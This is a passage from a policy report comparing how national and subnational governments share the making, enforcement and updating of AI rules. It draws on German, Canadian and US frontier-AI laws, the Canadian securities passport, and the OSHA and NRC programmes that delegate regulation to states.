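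The trap fits two smaller parts of the story better. The states wanted a veto over the rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision, because the sandboxes could affect their local economies, but the Bundestag left the veto out. The Bundesrat also suggested amending the constitution's section on "joint tasks", which the national government and the states plan and pay for together. Scharpf built much of his original argument on these tasks. Passing an amendment, or later undoing it, would take two-thirds of the votes in both chambers.

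Germany now has a uniform law with several sets of enforcers. The Federal Network Agency's coordination center must work towards common answers to legal questions, but it can't impose them on state authorities. VITAKO (2026), which represents municipal IT providers, wanted the center's interpretations to be binding. It warned that states could otherwise interpret the law differently, as they did with EU data protection law. If that happened, a company selling the same chatbot to 16 state governments would have the same duties everywhere but might have to prove compliance in different ways.

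### Canada after its federal AI bill

Canada has no general AI law like the EU's. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill, C-27. The Act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which critics thought gave the government too much discretion. The bill was still in committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the suspension of Parliament. The suspension ended all unfinished government bills.

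Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the country should emphasize warnings and regulation less. He prioritized helping businesses adopt AI and new privacy law. A privacy law can protect people whose data an AI system uses, but it would do little to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

The provinces have regulated particular uses of AI. Since September 2023, Quebec has required businesses to tell people when a computer alone makes a decision about them using their personal information. People can ask for the main reasons and present their case to an employee. A 2024 Ontario law lets the province require public bodies to disclose their use of AI and manage the risks, but leaves most of the details to regulations. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 workers have had to say in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants.

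These duties fall on deployers, and a company can meet them province by province. A law on frontier developers would raise a harder question about which level of government has the power to act. Canada's long dispute over who regulates securities, such as company shares, shows how the courts might answer it.

### Two rulings on a national securities regulator

Canada has no national securities regulator. Each of its ten provinces and three territories has its own, although investors and companies trade across the country. The federal government drafted a law to create a single national regulator and asked the Supreme Court whether the law was valid.

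In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected a draft federal securities law. Parliament can regulate trade matters that concern the country as a whole, including risks that could spread through the entire financial system. But the draft also covered the everyday conduct of brokers and the sale of individual investments, which fell under the provinces' power over property and civil rights. The Court suggested that the federal and provincial governments cooperate.

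Several Canadian governments planned a common securities regulator based on a model provincial law, along with a narrower federal law on risks to the whole financial system. Quebec challenged the plan, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld it in 2018. A council of ministers would have to approve changes to the model law, but the Court held that the council couldn't bind any legislature. India's Supreme Court later took a similar view of the GST Council. Quebec and Alberta still refused to join, and the participating governments stopped work in 2021.

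By analogy with the securities rulings, Parliament would have its best case for regulating the catastrophic risks of frontier models, because those risks cross provincial borders and no province can control them alone. Its case for regulating how a local clinic or employer uses AI would be weaker. Parliament could also use its criminal law power to ban dangerous releases, so the securities rulings don't settle the limits of a federal AI law.

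### How the securities passport works

While governments argued about a national regulator, most of the existing regulators built a simpler system. Under the "passport", which began in 2008, one regulator's decision takes effect in the other participating provinces and territories. A company that wants to sell shares to the public follows these steps:

1. It files its prospectus, the document that describes the investment, with its principal regulator, normally the one where it has its head office.
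2. The principal regulator reviews the prospectus under rules that are largely the same across the country.
3. If that regulator approves it, the laws of the other participating provinces treat it as approved there too.
4. The company still files documents and pays fees in each province where it sells, and each regulator can still act against fraud.

This is mutual acceptance. The participants keep their own laws and regulators, but they don't repeat each other's reviews.

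Ontario is the only province or territory that has not joined the passport system. It preferred a single national regulator and argued that the passport didn't go far enough. The others accept Ontario's decisions anyway, so a Toronto company can use the system in the rest of Canada. A Vancouver company that wants to sell in Ontario needs a separate decision from the Ontario regulator, although the two regulators coordinate their reviews. Ontario can stay out because it has the country's largest stock exchange, and the other provinces would hurt their own investors by shutting out its companies.

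Mutual acceptance could start a race to the bottom if companies chose their own regulator, since a lax one would attract the most applications. The passport limits this by using common rules and assigning each company a regulator based on the location of its head office. A foreign company is assigned to the regulator in the province with which it has the strongest connection. An AI passport would need a similar rule for foreign companies, because most frontier developers have their headquarters outside Canada.

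Suppose Quebec and British Columbia both required an outside test of software that decides which hospital patients need urgent care. They would first have to agree on what the test measured. British Columbia could then review a Vancouver company's software, and Quebec would accept the result. If Quebec worried that the software missed symptoms described in French, it could ask for one more test without repeating the rest.

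California, New York and Illinois could likewise accept a single incident report without giving up their own penalties or investigations. Their definitions already match, and agreeing on definitions was the hardest part of building the Canadian system.

### Comparing the three decision rules

| Rule | Speed | Protection of minorities | Risk of weak rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | Slow, because any government can stop a change | Strong: each government has a veto | Low for a strict rule already in force, if someone enforces it; high if the rule is weak or outdated |
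| Qualified majority | Faster, because a few opponents can't stop a change | Moderate: a large enough group can block, but smaller groups can lose | Depends on what the majority wants |
| Mutual acceptance | Fast for each review, once governments agree on common standards | Strong: each government keeps its own law and can usually withdraw | High if companies can choose a lax reviewer; lower with a common minimum and assigned reviewers |

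Unanimity is especially hard to reach in large groups. If each of Brazil's 27 state-level governments independently had a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, all of them would agree only about 6% of the time. If only 18 had to agree, the proposal would almost always pass. Real governments influence each other, so the difference between the two rules is probably smaller, but each additional government with a veto still makes a change less likely.

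Unanimity makes it equally hard to weaken a rule and to strengthen it. This is useful if governments start with a demanding audit requirement and worry that a later majority will drop it. It is dangerous if they start with a computing threshold that becomes outdated, because a single state that hosts frontier developers could block any update. Requiring a joint vote only for changes that loosen a rule would avoid this problem, but governments would have to agree on which changes count as loosening.

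Mutual acceptance avoids most of these votes, but a government that accepts another's review also accepts any mistakes in it. If British Columbia failed to notice that the hospital software missed strokes, patients in Quebec would be at risk too. Canadian securities regulators can still stop trading of an investment in their own province after another regulator has approved it. Under an AI passport, Quebec would need a similar power to suspend the software in its own hospitals while British Columbia repeated the review.

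## Who enforces and updates a shared rule?

A state that copies another's law, or accepts another's reviews, relies on officials it doesn't control. Two states with identically worded statutes can still treat the same company differently, because their officials may interpret the words differently, pursue different kinds of cases or have different levels of staffing.

### How one text becomes several rules

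Even the three American frontier laws can be read in different ways. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that under SB 53 a large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, while New York's amendments use the word "handles". Gluck thinks the difference may not matter, though "handles" might mean that New York expects working procedures.

Suppose a framework says only that the developer "considers" outside testing before each release. A California official might accept that as an approach, while a New York official might ask which tests the developer ran. The New York office could then make its reading a regulation, because it can write rules "as needed". California's law gives its agency no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A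 developer with one national framework would then follow New York's interpretation in California too.

A rule can also cover developers whom its penalties do not. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York requires every frontier developer to report incidents but applies civil penalties only to large ones. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law but not owe the civil penalty.

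In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, so enforcement can change after an election even if the statute stays the same.

### Who can bring a case?

Governments can assign enforcement to one national regulator, let states enforce a national law, or have several governments enforce their own laws against the same company (parallel enforcement).

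| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One national regulator | American nuclear power plants | One interpretation, and one team of scarce experts | If the regulator fails to act, nobody else can |
| States enforce national law | American workplace safety plans | More inspectors, closer to the companies | Some states enforce weakly, so someone has to supervise them |
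| Parallel enforcement | The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | One state can act when another doesn't | Repeated investigations and conflicting interpretations |

If three attorneys general each had a 50% chance of pursuing a violation and decided independently, the chance of at least one acting would be 87.5%. The company might also face three investigations and three penalties for the same conduct.

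The FRONTIER Act would combine a national regulator with state lawsuits. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let a state attorney general who opts in receive incident reports and sue for national penalties or a court order. But if the U.S. attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case stops and resumes only if the national case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient national settlement might therefore end a stronger state case.

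State attorneys general may be unable to opt in at first. They must do so under regulations from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, but the bill says only that this official "may" write those regulations, and it sets no deadline. An administration that wanted to keep states out could try to delay the regulations.

### A stolen model

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer finds that thieves have copied the weights of its newest frontier model. At 9 a.m. on March 22, it learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result. The table gives the reporting deadlines for California (from Counsel Stack's text), New York (from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting*, 2026) and Illinois (from the Illinois General Assembly's text). The last row assumes that the FRONTIER Act is in force and its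 reporting system is open.

| Law | Report on the theft alone | Report after the death | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | None | April 6 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | None | March 25, 9 a.m. | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | None | March 25, 9 a.m. | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | March 4, 9 a.m. | Update to the first report, as necessary | Under secretary of commerce for AI security |

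If the attack still puts other patients in imminent danger, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. All four texts contain this duty, and one call could probably satisfy them all.

The national official would hear about the theft three weeks before New York and Illinois, and 33 days before California's deadline. In that time, officials could warn hospitals or ask other developers to look for the same intruder. The states lose this warning because of a late change to SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the amendments legislators made to answer opponents. One amendment limited certain incidents to those that "actually result in harm", and New York and Illinois later copied the narrower wording.

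Three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of incident require no harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would also punish delay more heavily than New York does. It allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. But the bill would probably end the states' own reporting duties, so California, New York and Illinois would depend on the national official to pass warnings on.

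A rival U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further on near misses by requiring developers to report some cases in which luck, not their safeguards, prevented serious harm. The bill also covers dangerous capabilities and security breaches, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

### One form and one database

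After the hospital attack, the developer owes reports to four state offices. California, New York and Illinois all designed their reporting systems around the same four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. One web form could collect these and send a copy to each office. The statutes require each agency to set up a "mechanism" for reports, and a shared form would probably meet that requirement without new legislation.

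A single form would save the developer little money and help the governments more. If each filing cost $5,000 (an invented figure), sending a first report and two updates to four offices would cost $60,000, and a single form would cut that to $15,000. Each state must produce yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Without a shared case number, anyone adding up those totals would count the hospital attack three times.

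A shared database is harder to set up because the states have different rules on passing reports along. New York can send a report to "other governmental entities". California and Illinois list as permitted recipients their own legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which may not include an agency in another state. The shared form avoids this problem for first reports, since the developer sends them to every office, but it doesn't help when California's investigators later find something that New York should know.

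The database would therefore need some rules of its own:

- California and Illinois would need clear permission to share reports and later findings with other states.
- All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but another state's law might not. A state should need an equivalent exemption before it gets access.
- Only staff who need a report for their work should see it, and the system should record who opens it.
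- Details of a security hole should stay in a separate, restricted file until the developer has fixed it, because the database would itself attract thieves.

The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts licensed verifiers' reports from the national Freedom of Information Act but has no matching exemption for incident reports. The under secretary would have to limit access to incident reports, and the existing trade secrets exemption would cover some of their contents. A developer might still write less in its report if it feared that a competitor could obtain the rest.

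### Workplace safety: "at least as effective"

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state can take over workplace safety enforcement if its plan is "at least as effective" as the national program. The national agency, OSHA, pays up to half the cost. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico run plans that cover private employers, and several others cover only state and local government workers. When OSHA issues a new standard, these states normally have six months to adopt one at least as effective.

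OSHA first approves a state's plan while keeping its own power to enforce. Once the state has shown it can carry out the plan, OSHA can grant final approval and largely stop enforcing there. If the state later falls short, OSHA can revoke final approval and resume enforcing alongside the state, or withdraw approval of the whole plan.

Arizona has tested this sanction twice. A 2012 state law let most home builders wait until workers were 15 feet above the ground before protecting them from falls, while the national rule started at six feet. OSHA proposed in August 2014 to reject the state's rule and reconsider Arizona's final approval, and it rejected the rule in February 2015. Arizona's legislature had already provided that the law would lapse if OSHA rejected it, so the state returned to six feet after almost three years under the weaker rule.

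The second dispute began in June 2021, when OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect health care workers from COVID-19. States had 30 days to match it, and Arizona didn't. OSHA warned the state in October and proposed in April 2022 to revoke its final approval, also citing Arizona's low maximum penalties. That threat made Arizona change its law on penalties and emergency standards, and OSHA dropped the proposal in February 2023. But the change came too late to help the workers the emergency standard was meant to protect, because OSHA had withdrawn most of the standard in December 2021.

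The threat is also expensive to carry out, since OSHA would need enough inspectors to cover the state. OSHA did resume enforcement alongside North Carolina, which didn't yet have final approval, after a 1991 fire killed 25 workers at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet. The company had locked exit doors, and state inspectors had never visited the plant in its 11 years of operation.

In 2011 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that OSHA had not determined whether state plans met its test of being at least as effective as the federal program, partly because it measured activities, such as inspections, more than results. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported that states had trouble hiring, training and keeping inspectors. It also said OSHA needed faster ways to help a failing program.

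An AI law that let states run their own programs would have the same difficulty. Catastrophes are rare, so a state that never checked safety frameworks could report the same number of deaths as one that checked them thoroughly. A national supervisor would have to test the states' reviews directly, for example by giving each state the same flawed framework and seeing which flaws its staff found.

### Nuclear materials: which rules have to match?

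Hospitals, oil drillers and builders use radioactive materials that could injure people or be used in a crude weapon. Since 1959 the national government has been able to hand regulation of most of these materials to a state by agreement, and about 40 states have signed. Each Agreement State issues licenses and inspects users under its own law, and usually pays for the work itself. The national Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still regulates nuclear power plants.

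The NRC sorts its rules into compatibility categories, which determine where a state has to copy the national text and where it can differ. The last column shows how a national AI law might use them.

| Category | What it covers | What a state must do | Possible AI equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Basic radiation standards and shared terms | Adopt an essentially identical rule | The definition of a critical safety incident |
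| B | Activities that cross state borders, such as transport | Adopt an essentially identical rule | The format of a developer's safety reports |
| C | Other rules needed to avoid conflicts and gaps | Meet the same essential objective; it can be stricter | Incident deadlines and audits |
| D | Matters that don't affect compatibility | Nothing | How a state funds its AI office |
| Health and safety | Rules that needn't match for compatibility but matter for safety | Meet the same essential objective | Whistleblower channels |
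| NRC | Powers reserved to the national regulator | Leave the subject alone | Emergency orders to suspend a model |

Sorting rules one by one avoids having to make a whole statute either a floor or a ceiling. If California and New York had to use the same definition of an incident but could set shorter reporting deadlines than the national one, a developer would face little extra work. Disputes would be over which category a rule belongs in. Developers would want outside audits in category B, where no state could demand more, while Illinois would want them in category C, where states could.

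Teams of NRC and state officials review each state's program every few years to check that it protects health and safety and that its rules are compatible with the NRC's. After a bad review, the NRC can monitor the program more closely, put it on probation, suspend the agreement or terminate it. In an emergency, it can suspend an agreement immediately. The NRC put Georgia on probation in 2013 and lifted it after the state improved its program. The steps short of termination make the NRC's threat to take back authority easier to use than OSHA's. States also report serious events to the NRC, which keeps the reports in a national database much like the one AI regulators would need.

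GAO investigators have tested the licensing system with fake companies. In 2007 they got a license from the NRC within 28 days, but withdrew a second application, in Maryland, after officials of that Agreement State said they would visit the company first. In a later test, which GAO reported in 2016, one of three attempts succeeded, with a state regulator, and the investigators used that license to arrange purchases that totaled a more dangerous quantity of material. Since both the national regulator and a state regulator licensed fake companies, centralizing the work would not by itself have solved the problem.

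### How fast can a rule change?

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. On November 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much time horizons would grow during several legal waiting periods if that pace continued.

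| Step | Example | Time | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new threshold takes effect | FRONTIER Act | At least 180 days after final publication | About 3 times |
| States match a new national standard | Workplace safety plans | 6 months | About 3 times |
| Officials review the rules each year | The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks | 12 months | About 10 times |
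| Officials review thresholds | FRONTIER Act | Up to 2 years | About 100 times |
| States match a changed national rule | Nuclear Agreement States | Usually up to 3 years | About 1,000 times |

The trend may not last, and a model's danger doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the software tasks it can finish. Still, models could change a great deal during a single review period.

Legislators can delegate changes to an agency so that they don't have to vote on each one. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary set and tighten minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The under secretary could also raise thresholds but not lower them. The rival House bill would let the commerce secretary add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general use regulations to change which developers it covered. Legislators replaced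 this power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to the Assembly committee's list.

Delegating rules to an agency doesn't guarantee speed. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard, because the process required evidence, consultation and reviews. An AI agency would need a faster procedure for urgent changes, perhaps a temporary rule that takes effect immediately and lapses unless the agency completes the normal process.

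A law can also adopt a technical standard written by someone else. If it names a particular edition, it goes out of date when experts revise the standard. OSHA adopted hundreds of chemical exposure limits in 1971, many from a private organization's 1968 list. Most remain in force, although that organization has revised its figures many times. If the law automatically adopts each new edition, it stays current, but the private body can then change people's legal duties, and some courts object to that. US federal agencies generally have to approve each edition. As a compromise, a new edition could take effect after 60 days unless the regulator objected.

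The three state frontier laws use a weaker version of this method. They require developers to explain in a framework how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. When experts publish a better test for biological risks, a developer has to address it in the framework but doesn't necessarily have to run it.

A review date makes officials look at a rule without making anyone change it. Yearly reports in New York and Illinois must include any recommended updates, but legislators can ignore those recommendations. An expiry date forces a decision, but if legislators can't agree, the protection disappears. Expiry dates therefore suit exemptions better than duties. For example, a law could let a regulator raise the computing threshold for two years at a time. If the regulator did nothing, the lower threshold would return and the law would cover more models.

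### What agencies have today

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under its frontier AI law, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet.

The California office that receives incident reports is large, but it mainly deals with disasters. The governor's 2026–27 budget includes 1,914 positions and $3 billion for the office, including $2.4 billion for a program of grants and disaster funding (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). These totals don't show how many employees can judge a frontier model. The office does at least connect the work to people who know computer security, since it uses the page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* to explain developers' duty to submit summaries of internal risks.

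California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more active on other AI harms. According to the blog The Criterion AI, which cites a Reuters interview, in February he was building an AI oversight program and investigating xAI over sexual images its chatbot made of people without their consent. That case concerns how people used a product, so it would give investigators little practice in checking a safety framework.

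New York starts with more relevant experience. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. In January 2025, the department fined PayPal $2 million over security failures that exposed customers' Social Security numbers. Large developers will pay for the new AI office, so its budget should depend less on the legislature's priorities. But the department can't itself impose the frontier law's main penalties and has to persuade the attorney general to sue.

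Illinois's emergency management agency already licenses radioactive materials under the nuclear Agreement State program. Its staff know how to inspect dangerous technology and work with a national regulator, but the agency would have to hire people who understand AI models.

At the national level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but has no power to punish developers. The commerce secretary created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could close it. A June amendment from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a similar center by statute. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that President Trump also signed an order in June for the government to review new frontier models, but that developers take part voluntarily.

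The FRONTIER Act would give its new under secretary much more to do. The under secretary's office would have to write three sets of regulations within 180 days, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The new national office would need people who understand both frontier models and formal inspections. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to have both kinds of expertise at first, so the national office would compete for them with the states, audit firms and developers.
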